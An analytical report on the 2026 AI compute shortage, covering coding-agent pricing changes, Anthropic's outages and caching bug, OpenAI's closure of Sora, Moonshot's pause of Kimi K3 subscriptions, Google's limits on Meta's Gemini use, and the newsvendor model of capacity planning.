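Other sellers of coding agents changed their terms in the same months. GitHub, Microsoft's code-hosting company, sells Copilot, a coding assistant that runs on models from several labs. It added limits on 10 April, and on 20 April it stopped accepting new individual subscribers, tightened the limits again and removed Anthropic's Opus models from the $10 plan. GitHub explained that agents had changed Copilot's demand for compute and that a handful of requests now commonly cost more than the plan's monthly price. It kept a cap per session, to prevent overload at busy times, and a cap per week, to control the cost of long jobs run in parallel.

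A week later GitHub announced that it would bill monthly subscribers by the token from 1 June (GitHub, 2026). Until then it had counted "premium requests", so a quick question and a coding session of several hours could cost the user the same. The $10 plan now includes $10 of tokens at the labs' list prices, enough for two or three sessions like the one in the example. GitHub began to reopen subscriptions on 17 June (GitHub, *Copilot individual plan sign-ups are reopening*, 2026).

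GitHub mentioned no new chips when it reopened Copilot to new users, so the shortage seems to have been mostly a pricing problem. Under the old plan, GitHub lost money on heavy users and turned new users away. It could admit people again once users paid for their own tokens, although the higher cost presumably also led some of them to use Copilot less.

OpenAI made a similar change for businesses on 2 April. *Codex now offers pay-as-you-go pricing for teams* (2026) describes Codex-only seats that are billed by the token, with no fixed fee or rate limit. OpenAI had previously charged companies a flat rate per message, according to The Decoder's *The AI industry is running out of compute*. OpenAI kept the flat fee for individuals, added a $100 plan for long coding sessions, and adjusted the $20 plan to favour many short sessions over a single intensive one. On 24 June it stopped selling the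 token-billed seats to new customers on its Business plan and gave no reason.

Windsurf had charged the same number of credits for simple and complex requests, so users avoided small questions and crammed several jobs into one prompt. On 19 March Cognition replaced the credits with daily and weekly token allowances. Subscribers on the $20 plan can expect 7 to 27 messages a day with the most capable models and 47 to 190 with the lightest. The ranges are wide because some messages start much larger jobs than others.

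| Product | Date in 2026 | What the flat fee covers | Use beyond that |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windsurf | 19 March | A daily and a weekly token allowance | Billed at API prices |
| Codex-only business seats | 2 April | No flat fee | Every token billed, with no cap |
| Claude in outside tools | Early April | Nothing | Billed by the token |
| GitHub Copilot | 1 June | Tokens worth the price of the plan | More tokens at list prices |

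All four changes make heavy users pay for each extra token, but the plans differ in how much they still share costs between users. Windsurf and Claude's own apps still give everyone an allowance that light users do not use up. Copilot's individual plans are now close to prepaid tokens. Anthropic could also have moved Claude Code to a higher price, and in the third week of April users thought it was about to. Willison (2026), in *Changes to GitHub Copilot Individual plans*, describes brief confusion over whether the tool would cost $100 a month, which ended with no change.

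### Outages and software faults

Customers also lost access during outages. Claude's API was up 98.95 percent of the time over the 90 days to 8 April 2026, according to the Journal, which amounts to nearly 23 hours of downtime. Established cloud services usually commit to 99.99 percent, which would allow 13 minutes over the same period. In April the outages came to around 30 minutes a day, about twice the earlier average, according to The Economist. Some business customers left. David Hsu, the head of the software company Retool, preferred Opus 4.6 but moved his company's agent to an OpenAI model because "Anthropic has just been going down all the time".

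Subscribers instead complained that Claude Code had become worse and was using up their limits too quickly. From 23 March, users on the $100 and $200 plans reported exhausting a five-hour allowance in one or two hours. Anthropic later traced the loss of quality to three of its own changes: the lower default reasoning level, a caching bug, and an instruction to write less.

The bug shows how much depends on the cache. On 26 March Anthropic changed Claude Code to delete the model's old reasoning from sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. The cache for those sessions had already expired, so a shorter history would make them cheaper to resume. The software was supposed to delete the reasoning once, but it did so again on every later turn. This changed the stored history each time, so much of it could no longer be read from the cache. Claude lost the reasoning behind its earlier edits,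 and Anthropic believes that the extra processing also used up users' limits faster. In the example session, losing the cache entirely would multiply the cost by six and a half, so a partial loss could easily empty an allowance two or three times as fast. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.

Cutting tokens can raise costs or lower quality even when there is no bug. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* cites an experiment that removed 38.4 percent of the tokens agents received from their tools. The bill rose by 6.8 percent because the agents used extra turns to work out what was missing and read it again. On 16 April, alongside the new Opus 4.7, Anthropic introduced an instruction to write less. It lowered scores on one of the company's tests by 3 percent, and Anthropic withdrew it after four days.

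These faults explain much of what subscribers noticed, but not all of it, because complaints about limits started three days before the caching bug and the announcement about peak hours. A third, undisclosed fault is possible, since an earlier caching bug had forced Anthropic to reset limits less than a month before. Anthropic may also have begun tightening the peak-hour limits before it said so. After 28 March, the end of the double allowance would have made the normal one feel small.

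The faults do not explain the outages. The 98.95 percent uptime figure is for the API, and Anthropic says its three changes affected Claude Code and two related products but not the API or the systems that run the models. Anthropic's post gives no cause for the downtime. The link to a chip shortage rests on timing, since outages became common from mid-February, when revenue was growing fastest. Overloaded hardware would produce that pattern, but so would engineers changing systems in a hurry to keep up with growth, and no public information shows which explanation is right.

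### When the new chips arrived

Software faults do not seem to have been the reason for the tight limits. Anthropic had repaired all the faults by 20 April, and it refilled every subscriber's allowance once, on 23 April. But it kept using up allowances faster at peak hours for another two weeks, until it announced that it would rent SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre.

On 6 May, the day of that announcement, Anthropic doubled Claude Code's five-hour limits on its paid plans, removed the peak-hour reduction for individual subscribers and raised the API limits for Opus. In *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX*, it attributed these changes to the new capacity. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, said on stage that the deal was meant to raise limits for the Pro and Max plans, according to Ars Technica's *Anthropic raises Claude Code usage limits, credits new deal with SpaceX*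 (2026). The peak-hour reduction is the most important of these changes because it was the measure most closely tied to Anthropic's chips being fully in use, and the company dropped it as soon as more chips were on the way.

Anthropic raised the limits immediately, although the chips were to arrive over the following weeks. It was either relying on capacity from its other recent deals or accepting a few difficult weeks. It also had a commercial reason to raise the limits at a developer conference, because OpenAI had promised to double its own limits when Anthropic capped usage at peak hours, according to Axios. Anthropic could have relaxed the limits earlier by taking chips from research, which used most of its compute.

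Anthropic's list of changes on 6 May did not include the rule on outside tools, which fits the view that this rule was mainly about price. The weekly limits, which control the total use of the heaviest subscribers, also stayed the same that day. A week later Anthropic raised them by 50 percent for Claude Code in a promotion that it extended to 19 July, after which they were to return to normal (*Claude Code May–July 2026 weekly limits promotion* (2026)). A lab that offers extra capacity for a fixed period probably expects demand to catch up, or wants to see how much people use before committing itself.

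## OpenAI's closure of Sora

Anthropic dealt with its chip shortage in the spring of 2026 by limiting how much each customer could use. In the same weeks, OpenAI gave up a whole product, announcing on 24 March that it would end Sora, its video generator, less than six months after launching the Sora app. According to OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*, the app and website closed on 26 April, and the API was due to close on 24 September.

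OpenAI had first shown Sora in February 2024 and opened it to the public that December. The app came out on 30 September 2025 with a better model, Sora 2. Users typed a description or uploaded their own faces, and a few minutes later got a ten-second video they could share in a feed. OpenAI also had a research purpose for Sora, arguing in *Sora 2 is here* (2025) that AI systems would need training on video to understand the physical world.

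OpenAI closed Sora abruptly. It had extended the Sora API on 12 March and added a video editor to the app on 19 March, according to TechInformed. Disney had agreed to invest $1 billion in OpenAI and license its characters for Sora, but many Disney executives learned of the closure less than an hour before the public did, Jin and Toonkel (2026) reported in *The Sudden Fall of OpenAI’s Most Hyped Product Since ChatGPT* for The Wall Street Journal.

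OpenAI said it was closing Sora because it wanted to focus and because demand for compute was growing, according to a statement quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app* (2026). The Sora researchers would continue simulating the physical world, now for robotics. Altman later compared the decision with the days of GPT-3, when OpenAI stopped several projects that were going well, including robotics, to put its chips and researchers into language models (TheWrap's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI and Disney Are Still in Talks About Collaborating*).

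### The compute in a ten-second clip

Sora works on the whole clip at once, whereas a language model writes token by token. It is a diffusion transformer, according to the newsletter Roko's Basilisk. Such a model starts from random noise and removes a little of it in each of many passes until a video is left. In each pass it compares small patches of the clip with one another, both within and between frames, because a ball that leaves a hand in one frame has to be in the right place in the next.

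The number of comparisons can grow with the square of the number of patches. Suppose a picture has 1,000 patches, and a ten-second clip, after compression, has 60 slices of time with 1,000 patches each. If the model compares every patch with every other, one pass takes a million comparisons for the picture and 3.6 billion for the clip. A clip twice as long would take four times as many. Engineers can skip some of the comparisons, and the model's other work grows only in proportion to the number of patches, so the real gap in this example is smaller than 3,600 to 1 but still at least 60 to 1.

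The best published estimate of what a Sora clip costs to generate comes from Deepak Mathivanan, a Cantor Fitzgerald analyst whom Forbes interviewed in November 2025. He assumed a ten-second clip takes about 40 minutes of chip time, spread over four chips, at a rental price of just under $2 an hour, which gives about $1.30 a clip. Forbes compared this with OpenAI's API prices, which were $1 for such a clip and $3 for one from the larger Sora 2 Pro (Windows Central). Those prices support the estimate only if OpenAI was selling at about cost. An analyst at the research firm SemiAnalysis called the estimate reasonable, and OpenAI declined to comment, according to Dataconomy (2025).

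Three ten-second Sora clips cost OpenAI about $4 to make, roughly what a customer pays for the average coding session in the earlier example.

Forbes also estimated that Sora cost $15 million a day, and many later articles repeated this figure as fact. The estimate was based on a guess that a quarter of 4.5 million users each posted ten videos a day, or about 11 million clips, but the 4.5 million were downloads. According to Similarweb data cited by Jin and Toonkel, Sora had about a million users at its peak and under 500,000 some months later. Jin and Toonkel's source said Sora was losing roughly $1 million a day. At $1.30 a clip, that would pay for about 770,000 clips, or one or two a day for each remaining user, which is much easier to believe.

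The number of chips the closure could free depends on how much Sora cost to run. At $2 an hour per chip, $1 million a day rents about 21,000 chips around the clock. If they were H100s, that would be a little over 1 percent of OpenAI's fleet, estimated at 1.74 million H100e at the end of 2025. At $15 million a day, it would be about 18 percent.

### What the same chips could earn elsewhere

Sora brought in little revenue. PetaPixel's *The Sora Embarrassment is a Reflection of OpenAI’s Juvenile Culture* (2026), an opinion piece, puts the total at $1.4 million, which probably leaves out API sales and any ChatGPT subscriptions bought for Sora. The table compares this total with the cost of the chips and with the two labs' whole businesses. Neither lab is purely a coding business, but Anthropic is the closest stand-in for one because it sells mostly to companies and has Claude Code.

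| Product or company | Revenue per dollar of compute spent on serving users | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Sora app, to March 2026 | Under $0.01 | $1.4m against $1m a day for 175 days |
| Sora 2 on the API | $0.77 | $1 price against the $1.30 estimate |
| OpenAI, all products, 2025 | About $1.50 | Reported margin of 33 percent |
| Anthropic, all products, first half of 2026 | About $6.80 | Filing; leaves out free users |

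The figures in the first two rows are rough, because the $1 million a day may include costs other than chips and the loss probably changed as use fell. But the gap between the app and OpenAI's average is more than a hundredfold, and no plausible correction would close it.

OpenAI could have used Sora's chips for coding tools. A business spends about $150 a month on Codex per developer, the middle of OpenAI's range, and at the company's 2025 margin that takes about $100 of compute. The $30 million a month that Sora was losing could therefore have paid for the compute to serve some 300,000 developers. By running Sora, which brought in a few hundred thousand dollars a month, OpenAI was giving up perhaps $45 million in monthly Codex sales, or the experiments it could have run on the same chips.

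Demand for those other uses was rising quickly. OpenAI's API traffic rose from 6 billion to 15 billion tokens a minute between October and late March, the Journal reported in Hindustan Times. That is growth of about 18 percent a month, or a doubling roughly every four months. If the count includes history that coding agents read from the cache, the compute used grew more slowly than the token count. Codex went from almost nothing in January to 5 million users by about the start of June, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, said in an interview summarised in Podcast Digest's *OpenAI CFO Sarah Friar*.

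OpenAI also expected a jump in demand for computing power. Heath (2026) reports in *Why OpenAI killed Sora* that the company had just finished pre-training a model code-named Spud, which Altman told staff would be ready within weeks. Finishing pre-training frees many chips, but the later stages of training use some of them, and serving customers uses the rest once the model is released. Jin and Toonkel report that OpenAI wanted more compute for the coding and business products that would run on Spud.

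In the spring Friar said in a video interview that OpenAI was making hard trades on "things we're not pursuing because we don't have enough compute". The Journal's article doesn't connect the remark to a particular product, but in June she named Sora's video generation as an example of a difficult choice about compute, according to Shortform (2026). As a finance chief raising money for data centres, Friar has reason to stress the shortage, though admitting to cancelled work is less flattering than claiming overwhelming demand.

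### Other reasons to close it

Sora's audience had shrunk by about half since its peak. Downloads were 1.4 million in February and 1.1 million for part of March, according to a copy of a Verge article on TechYes. If the March count stopped around the day of the closure announcement, downloads had levelled off at February's pace. An analyst quoted in the article thought they should have been growing, since OpenAI was bringing the app to new countries.

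Falling use makes a product less worth keeping, but it also reduces the number of chips the product needs. If Sora was using about 1 percent of the fleet, the app alone can hardly explain why OpenAI needed to close it. OpenAI would have freed more chips by dropping its plan to put video into ChatGPT, which had about 700 million weekly users in August 2025. If 5 percent of them made one clip a week, they would make 5 million clips a day and keep about 140,000 chips busy, nearly seven times as many as the app.

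The research team was also about to train a new video model for ChatGPT, but OpenAI cancelled the run after working out the cost. Training a video model can take a large part of a lab's chips, as training Hailuo 02 did at MiniMax. OpenAI's researchers can see on an internal dashboard how many chips each group has, and Jin and Toonkel found that some were surprised at how many went to Sora.

Sora's losses of a million dollars a day, or $365 million a year, were small for a company of OpenAI's size. Field's *OpenAI shuts down Sora video generator* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced around the same time that its latest funding round had passed $120 billion. OpenAI could easily have paid for Sora, but chips were harder to get, since the hourly price of Nvidia's Blackwell chips had risen 48 percent in two months. The losses may still have mattered to executives preparing to sell shares. Semafor's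 *OpenAI shuts down Sora gaming app* (2026) quotes one of them calling Sora "currently completely unsustainable".

Sora had also caused legal and public trouble. AP (2026) reported alarm in Hollywood and elsewhere, and OpenAI removed Martin Luther King Jr.'s likeness after his estate complained about videos of him. Some employees worried that a feed of low-quality clips would hurt the company's reputation. These problems are a good reason to close a social app, but a weaker reason to end an API for developers or stop a version for film studios that had safeguards and was weeks from release. The agreement with Disney should also have reduced the copyright risk. Jin and Toonkel say that the app was unprofitable and that OpenAI was watching its spending before a share sale, so Tangermann's *Slopped Out* goes too far in reading the Journal's account as ruling out both lawsuits and costs as the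 motive.

The best rival explanation is that OpenAI was narrowing its strategy. It had told employees to stop spending time on "side quests" and was merging its main products into one desktop application, according to Fortune (2026). On the day it announced the end of Sora, it also stopped trying to handle purchases inside ChatGPT and went back to helping people browse products (Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* (2026)). Processing purchases takes very little compute compared with video, so a chip shortage cannot explain that decision. Altman also said that, to succeed, the Sora app would have had to get people to watch a great many videos, which would have pushed OpenAI into decisions it did not want to make (MediaPost).

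Strategy and compute are hard to separate as reasons for the closure, because a company short of chips has to choose how to use them. If the only problem had been a shortage of chips to serve customers, OpenAI could have closed the free app and kept the API at a higher price. At about $2 a clip, Sora would have earned as much per dollar of compute as OpenAI's average, and the Pro version already cost $3. OpenAI closed the API anyway, either because it expected a much better return than its average from Codex and Spud, or because it did not want to keep training new video models, without which the API would soon have fallen behind competitors.

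Limited computing power probably determined the timing and scope of the closure, especially the cancelled training run and the end of video in ChatGPT. OpenAI might well have closed the app even with chips to spare. Nearly all the evidence comes from its executives or from unnamed people close to the company, and a shortage of chips is a more flattering explanation for a failed product than a loss of users. Reports that researchers were surprised by Sora's share of the chips give the compute explanation some support, because those researchers had no obvious reason to flatter the decision.

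### What OpenAI gave up

The largest loss was OpenAI's deal with Disney. Under the three-year agreement, Sora could have used more than 200 characters from Disney, Marvel, Pixar and Star Wars, and Disney was to invest $1 billion in OpenAI and become a major customer for ChatGPT and the API (OpenAI). The investment never went through. It would have been less than 1 percent of OpenAI's funding round, so the business Disney might have brought as a customer and the example it would have set for other studios probably mattered more. Jin and Toonkel describe the relationship as effectively dormant, but Altman has said the two companies are still talking about working together.

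The closure also gave other companies a reason not to rely on OpenAI's products. Developers who had built on the video API in early March, when OpenAI was adding features to it, had about six months to move to something else.

OpenAI lost the planned model and, later, the person who had led the research. Bill Peebles, one of Sora's two creators, had received an offer from Meta in 2025 and stayed after OpenAI raised his pay. By October 2026 he had left and co-founded a start-up that makes AI video for filmmakers. It is unclear whether he left because of the closure. The team continued its work on simulating the physical world, but that is a robotics project, with no product revenue to pay for its chips in the near term.

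### Where the chips went, and a possible return to video

Nobody outside OpenAI can trace the freed capacity, because the company publishes only totals for its fleet and Sora's API kept using some chips after the app closed. The saving was small enough to suggest that it was used up quickly. If OpenAI's API as a whole used a tenth of the company's chips in March, growth of 18 percent a month would take up another 1.8 percent of the fleet each month, and would use up the chips from the Sora app in about three weeks. The cancelled training run may have freed many more, but they were probably needed for Spud.

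The shortage continued. Friar said in June that OpenAI would still not have enough compute in 2026, and in September the company stopped selling its $200 plan to new customers after releasing GPT-6 Astra.

On 12 October 2026 The Information reported, citing one unnamed source, that OpenAI was in talks to give Sora to a start-up founded by Peebles, the film producer Jeffrey Katzenberg and Sujay Jaswa, a former finance chief of Dropbox. PYMNTS's *OpenAI’s Video Model Sora Could Get a Second Act* (2026) reported that the start-up would adapt the model and sell software and services built on it, though it was unclear whether OpenAI would hand over the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. The deal had not closed, and OpenAI would receive a share of the results (Xataka's *Hace siete meses, OpenAI mató su IA de generación de vídeo*).

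Such an arrangement would let OpenAI earn something from Sora without running another consumer app. It would also save OpenAI chips if the start-up rents its own, which is unclear from the reports. If OpenAI lets someone else run Sora, that would support the view that in March it still thought video was worth something, but less than other uses of the same chips.

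## Kimi K3 and Gemini: two developers that turned customers away

OpenAI closed Sora because it had better uses for the chips. In the same year, two other developers turned down business they wanted. Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, stopped taking new subscribers to its Kimi service in July 2026, about three days after releasing its Kimi K3 model. Google, which owns more AI chips than any other company, reportedly told Meta in March 2026 that it could not supply as much Gemini capacity as Meta wanted to buy.

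### Three days of Kimi K3

Moonshot released K3 on 16 July, according to the Beijing government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026). Caixin's *Kimi K3 Demand Surge Forces Moonshot AI to Pause Sign-Ups* (2026) gives 17 July. K3 beat the leading American models on some tests and came close to them on many others.

On the evening of Sunday 19 July, the Kimi team announced that Moonshot was immediately suspending new consumer subscriptions and would reopen them gradually as new capacity arrived. The team said that requests over the previous 48 hours had far exceeded the company's estimates and were nearing the most its chips could handle. The full Chinese notice appears in 杨 (2026), *月之暗面Kimi：算力紧缺，即日起暂停C端新用户订阅*. The company also wrote in English on X, "Our GPUs are feeling it," as quoted by Shen (2026) in *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China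 tech rivalry*.

Neither notice gave a number for the surge, so outsiders do not know how large it was. Moonshot's run-rate revenue passed $100 million in March, $200 million in May and $300 million in mid-June, with more than 70 percent of it coming from businesses using the API (虎嗅网's *Kimi刚登顶，就跟Anthropic学坏了* (2026)). Given that growth, its chips were probably busy before K3 came out.

K3 also needs a lot of computing power for each task. It launched with its longest thinking setting as the default, and Moonshot planned to add lighter settings later, according to Asianet Newsable's *China's Moonshot AI Halts New Kimi K3 Subscriptions Amid Demand* (2026). Users found that K3 tended to keep revising work that was nearly finished. The long thinking and the extra revision both increase the tokens used per task, and Moonshot could have reduced the thinking by offering a lighter setting at launch.

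The model also takes up a great deal of memory. It has 2.8 trillion parameters but uses only about 104 billion of them for any one token, according to ASCII.jp's *Fable級が無料”は本当か AI市場を震撼させた「Kimi K3」を試した結果*. This reduces the arithmetic, but the chips still have to hold all the parameters, which take up 1.56 terabytes. A machine with eight Nvidia B300 chips has about 2.3 terabytes of memory, so it can hold one copy of K3 with roughly 0.7 terabytes left for users' sessions. The parameters alone would take up 20 of the older H100 chips, which have 80 gigabytes each.

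### Who kept access, and when sales reopened

Existing subscribers kept all their benefits. In a second notice on 20 July, Kimi's *Notice on Membership Subscription Plan Adjustments* (2026), Moonshot said that old plans would renew as usual and that subscribers could upgrade from the 199-yuan plan to the 699-yuan one. Moonshot was protecting people who had already paid, not simply limiting total use, since upgrades also add to demand.

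Moonshot also kept selling tokens through its API. In the Chinese notice, Moonshot promised to put all existing compute into serving subscribers, but it cannot have meant this literally, since the API supplied most of its revenue. OpenAI made a similar choice two months later, when it closed its flat-fee $200 plan to new customers but kept selling tokens.

Moonshot had just raised its token prices. K3 costs $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, roughly three to four times as much as its predecessor, K2.6. The higher price did not prevent the shortage, partly because it did not apply to subscribers.

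Moonshot also used the pause to change its subscriptions. It first proposed to sell Kimi Code, its coding agent, separately from the chat and office products. A 269-yuan plan would have replaced the 199-yuan one, and 699 yuan would have bought 40 units of coding allowance instead of 60, raising the price per unit by half. Subscribers objected, and Moonshot withdrew the plans for revision. It said it lacked the computing capacity to sell them yet anyway.

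Sales were still closed on 2 August, when ASCII.jp's reviewer was on the waiting list. Kimi's *Membership Subscription Benefits* lists the new plans and their prices as of 19 October, so sales had reopened by then. Moonshot had said it would reopen places in batches, and Subscription Insider's *Moonshot AI Pauses New Kimi Subscriptions to Protect Existing Members* (2026) points out that this lets a company measure demand from each group before admitting the next.

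| Plan, October 2026 | Yuan per month | Agent credits, as a multiple of Go | Yuan per unit of credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go | 49 | 1 | 49.0 |
| Plus | 99 | 2 | 49.5 |
| Pro | 199 | 4 | 49.8 |
| Max | 699 | 14 | 49.9 |
| Ultra | 1,399 | 28 | 50.0 |

The last column assumes that Moonshot counts its multiples from the cheapest plan. The comparison from Plus to Ultra holds even if that assumption is wrong. A unit of credit costs the same on every plan, so heavy users get no discount like the one on OpenAI's $200 plan. Kimi Code comes with every plan except the cheapest, so Moonshot seems to have given up on selling it separately.

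Moonshot's problems continued after the reopening. It released an improved model, K3.1 Pro, on 24 October and apologised two days later for rate limits and for using up subscribers' quotas unnecessarily. It returned a quarter of the monthly allowance, about a week's use, to every subscriber, and began cutting needless calls to subagents (copies of the model that take on parts of a task) and shortening answers (凤凰网, *Kimi就K3.1 Pro限流致歉*, 2026). Using fewer tokens per task saves compute without turning customers away, though the refunded allowance added to demand in the meantime.

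### What export controls change

US export controls have restricted Chinese companies' access to advanced AI chips since 2022, and also restrict the equipment Chinese chipmakers would need to make substitutes. Yutong Zhang, Moonshot's president, said in early 2026 that "we didn't have the luxury to simply scale up compute", as quoted in Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026). She said this had pushed the company towards research and efficiency.

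More money would not necessarily have solved the problem. Moonshot has raised over $3.9 billion, and a tenth of that would rent about 22,000 H100s for a year at $2 an hour each. But export controls limit what Chinese data centres can buy, so Moonshot has far fewer options than Anthropic, which rented a whole data centre from SpaceX when it ran short in the spring.

The controls do not explain why the shortage came so suddenly. OpenAI and Anthropic, which can buy any chip on the market, also had to limit customers within days of a successful release, because no lab can install chips in 48 hours. The controls should instead affect how long a shortage lasts. OpenAI reopened its $200 plan after about three weeks (IT之家's *OpenAI 明日重开 200 美元档 ChatGPT-Pro 订阅*). Moonshot's pause lasted between two and thirteen weeks, too wide a range to show that the controls made it longer. Shen reports that many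 users also found K3 slower than its American rivals. Large batches, which get more out of scarce chips, would slow responses, but so would older chips.

It is also uncertain how well the controls worked against Moonshot. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House's science and technology office, said US intelligence shows the company obtained advanced Nvidia chips, according to am730's *月之暗面開放公眾使用Kimi K3*. He also accused it of training K3 on the output of Anthropic's Fable model. The US Treasury was considering sanctions. If Kratsios is right about the chips, the controls made them harder for Moonshot to get but did not block them completely, and the company still did not have enough.

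### Running K3 on other companies' chips

Moonshot's remedy was to publish K3's weights on 27 July, so that any company with enough hardware could run the model itself. OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish the weights of their best models. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Brookings Institution, told Scientific American (*China's open AI strategy is changing the race*) that "you basically unlock all that extra compute capacity that other people have invested in".

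On the day of the release, the marketplace OpenRouter already offered K3 from seven providers, most of them at Moonshot's own prices, according to Willison's *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (2026). ASCII.jp's reviewer, who could not get a Kimi subscription, instead paid $10 to use K3 through another company's service.

Moonshot's subscriptions were still closed a week after it released the weights. People on the waiting list were not using its chips, so it freed none when they went elsewhere. Existing subscribers had paid a flat fee and had little reason to leave for a service that charges by the token. API customers were the most likely to move, since they could get the same model elsewhere at the same price, perhaps faster. Each one who left would have freed chips, but Moonshot would have lost the revenue.

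Some of the demand that Moonshot turned away probably disappeared. At Moonshot's API prices, which am730 gives as 2 yuan per million cached input tokens, 20 yuan for uncached input and 100 yuan for output, the average coding session in the earlier example would cost about 40 yuan. The price of a 99-yuan subscription would cover about two and a half such sessions. Someone who had hoped to run an agent all month on that plan would use K3 much less when paying for every token. Some hosts sell packages, but in the one described in GMI Cloud's *Kimi K3 is Day 0 coming to GMI*, K3 draws on a monthly pool of credits at its published rate, which is close to prepaying for tokens.

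K3's open weights eased the shortage across the industry if hosts ran the model on chips that would otherwise have been idle, but not if it displaced other models. Hosts with many idle chips would normally undercut one another, and most of them matched Moonshot's price instead. This is weak evidence that few chips were idle, since it comes from the first day of sales and licence fees may also have kept prices up. K3's licence requires any hosting business with more than $20 million in annual revenue to sign an agreement with Moonshot first. The terms of those agreements are not public, but if they include a fee, Moonshot earns money from chips that it could not have bought.

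The arrangement also weakens the export controls in one respect. The controls limit the chips Moonshot can use, but once the weights are public, an American or European company can run K3 on the newest hardware. Chan thinks scarce compute makes this strategy more attractive to Chinese labs, although it does not fully explain their choice. Sanctions on Moonshot could restrict this hosting, since American hosts might then be unable to sign the agreement the licence requires.

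### Google's limit on Meta

The Financial Times reported on 28 June 2026, citing people familiar with the matter, that Google had told Meta around March that it could not provide all the Gemini capacity Meta wanted to buy. Google also restricted several other clients, but Meta was affected most because its demand was exceptionally high. Reuters, in an account carried by Hiru News as *Google limits Meta's use of its Gemini AI models*, said it could not immediately verify the report and that neither company had immediately responded to its questions. This evidence is weaker than the evidence for Moonshot's shortage, which Moonshot itself announced.

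The shortfall disrupted and delayed some of Meta's internal AI projects, which the press accounts do not name. Meta had been using Gemini for content moderation and safety work, and it responded by moving work to its own model, Muse Spark, according to The Next Web's *Google is rationing Gemini access to Meta* (2026). It also told staff to use tokens more efficiently. Cost may have been another reason for that instruction. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Plans to Crack Down on Employee Token Use* (2026) describes a memo from early June, first reported by The Information, in which Meta planned budgets and limits for employees' token use to control costs.

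Meta owned roughly 10 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, more than OpenAI rented, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). But Google keeps Gemini's weights private, so Meta could not run the model on its own machines as it could have run K3. It had to switch to a different model, and the time this took may be why projects slipped.

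### How Google divides its chips

Epoch AI estimates that Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, equivalent to roughly 5 million Nvidia H100 chips, of which about 4 million were probably in operation. Google says that about half of its machine learning compute goes to Google Cloud. That half includes the chips it rents to outside companies and the Gemini models it sells to businesses. The other half is used for Google DeepMind's research and training, and for the systems that choose what users see in Google's other products.

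| Part of Google's compute | Rough size, end of 2025 | Main uses |
|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud | 2 million H100e | Chips rented to other companies; Gemini for business customers |
| Everything else | 2 million H100e | DeepMind's research and training; recommendation systems and other internal work |

DeepMind's models account for some of the work in both halves. Epoch AI's best guess is that DeepMind's total, including the chips that serve Gemini to businesses, is slightly less than half of Google's compute. That would be somewhat under 2 million H100e, compared with about 1.7 million at OpenAI. The estimate is tentative, and Epoch AI does not claim to know which lab had more. Although Google owned the most chips, its AI lab was not clearly the best supplied.

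Meta's use of Gemini drew on the Cloud half of Google's computing power, where it competed with the capacity Google rents to AI companies, including Anthropic and Meta itself. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, has said that limited computing power held back Cloud's growth and contributed to a near doubling in one quarter of its backlog, the orders customers have signed but Google has yet to deliver, according to Ground News' *Google limits Meta's use of its Gemini AI models, FT reports* (2026). Google was promising capacity much faster than it could supply it, so new chips already had buyers when they arrived.

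The other half of Google's fleet had little capacity to spare either. Bloomberg's *Google's Own AI Researchers Jockey for Access to Its Computing* (2026) reports that Google's AI researchers have to queue for computing power. Google had also tied its consumer subscribers' limits to the compute their prompts use, and loosened them when people ran out after a handful of prompts. According to Digital Pakistan, a minor outlet, Google agreed in June to rent computing capacity from SpaceX for about $920 million a month. If that is accurate, Google, the largest owner of AI chips, was paying SpaceX nearly three quarters as much as Anthropic was.

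Google could still have served Meta by taking chips from other uses. A large order, say 50,000 H100e, would take a little over 1 percent of the chips in operation. By turning Meta down, Google showed that it valued the chips it would have had to move more in their existing uses than the extra sales to Meta at its current price. Google may also have wanted to hold back a rival, since Meta competes with it in advertising and AI. But Google restricted other clients as well, and it rents chips to Meta, so a shortage is the better explanation.

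### Size and the ratio of demand to capacity

Moonshot is a small company that had a sudden success, and Google has more chips than anyone. If a lab's size decided whether it ran short, Google should have been safe. What the two had in common was demand that exceeded capacity at the prices they charged. If customers want D units of compute and the company has set aside K for them, with K smaller than D, it has to turn away a share of demand equal to

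1 − K/D.

A lab with 20,000 chips and demand for 24,000 turns away a sixth of that demand, the same share as a company with 2 million chips and demand for 2.4 million.

Size does affect how far a given surge in demand moves the ratio. If a popular release brought in demand for another 10,000 chips, that would equal half of the smaller company's chips but only half a percent of the larger one's. A few days of excitement over K3 could therefore use up Moonshot's computing capacity, while Google refused sales only when demand from a customer as large as Meta came on top of a growing backlog. Google's shortage built up over months, partly because of contracts it had chosen to sign.

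K is also a decision, since both companies kept some chips for research. K3.1 Pro is K3 with further training, so Moonshot was using compute on its next model during or soon after the months when it was refusing subscribers. Google's researchers had to queue for chips, but they still got some that could have served Meta.

Google had more ways to relieve its shortage than Moonshot did. It designs its own chips, can afford to rent other companies' data centres, and can move work between Cloud and its other businesses. Moonshot had to wait for chips from a restricted market. Its quickest remedy was to let other companies run K3. This made the model available to customers Moonshot could not serve, but Moonshot's own subscriptions stayed closed.

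## How much capacity to buy in advance: Anthropic and OpenAI

Google and Moonshot ran short because demand outgrew the chips they had set aside. A lab usually has to decide how much capacity to order long before it knows the demand. Anthropic orders its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. If it orders too little, it has to refuse customers or rent more chips at short notice for a higher price, and if it orders too much, it pays for chips that its customers don't need.

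### The best order when demand is uncertain

Economists call this the newsvendor problem, after a newspaper seller who buys copies in the morning without knowing how many people will want one. Suppose a lab loses u for each unit of capacity it lacks and o for each unit it doesn't need. It has ordered Q units and is considering one more. F(Q) is the probability that demand turns out to be Q or less. With that probability the lab doesn't need the extra unit and loses o. Otherwise the extra unit saves it u. The lab should keep adding units until the expected loss equals the expected saving:

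u · (1 − F(Q)) = o · F(Q), which gives F(Q) = u / (u + o).

In other words, the lab should order enough that its chance of having sufficient capacity is u / (u + o).

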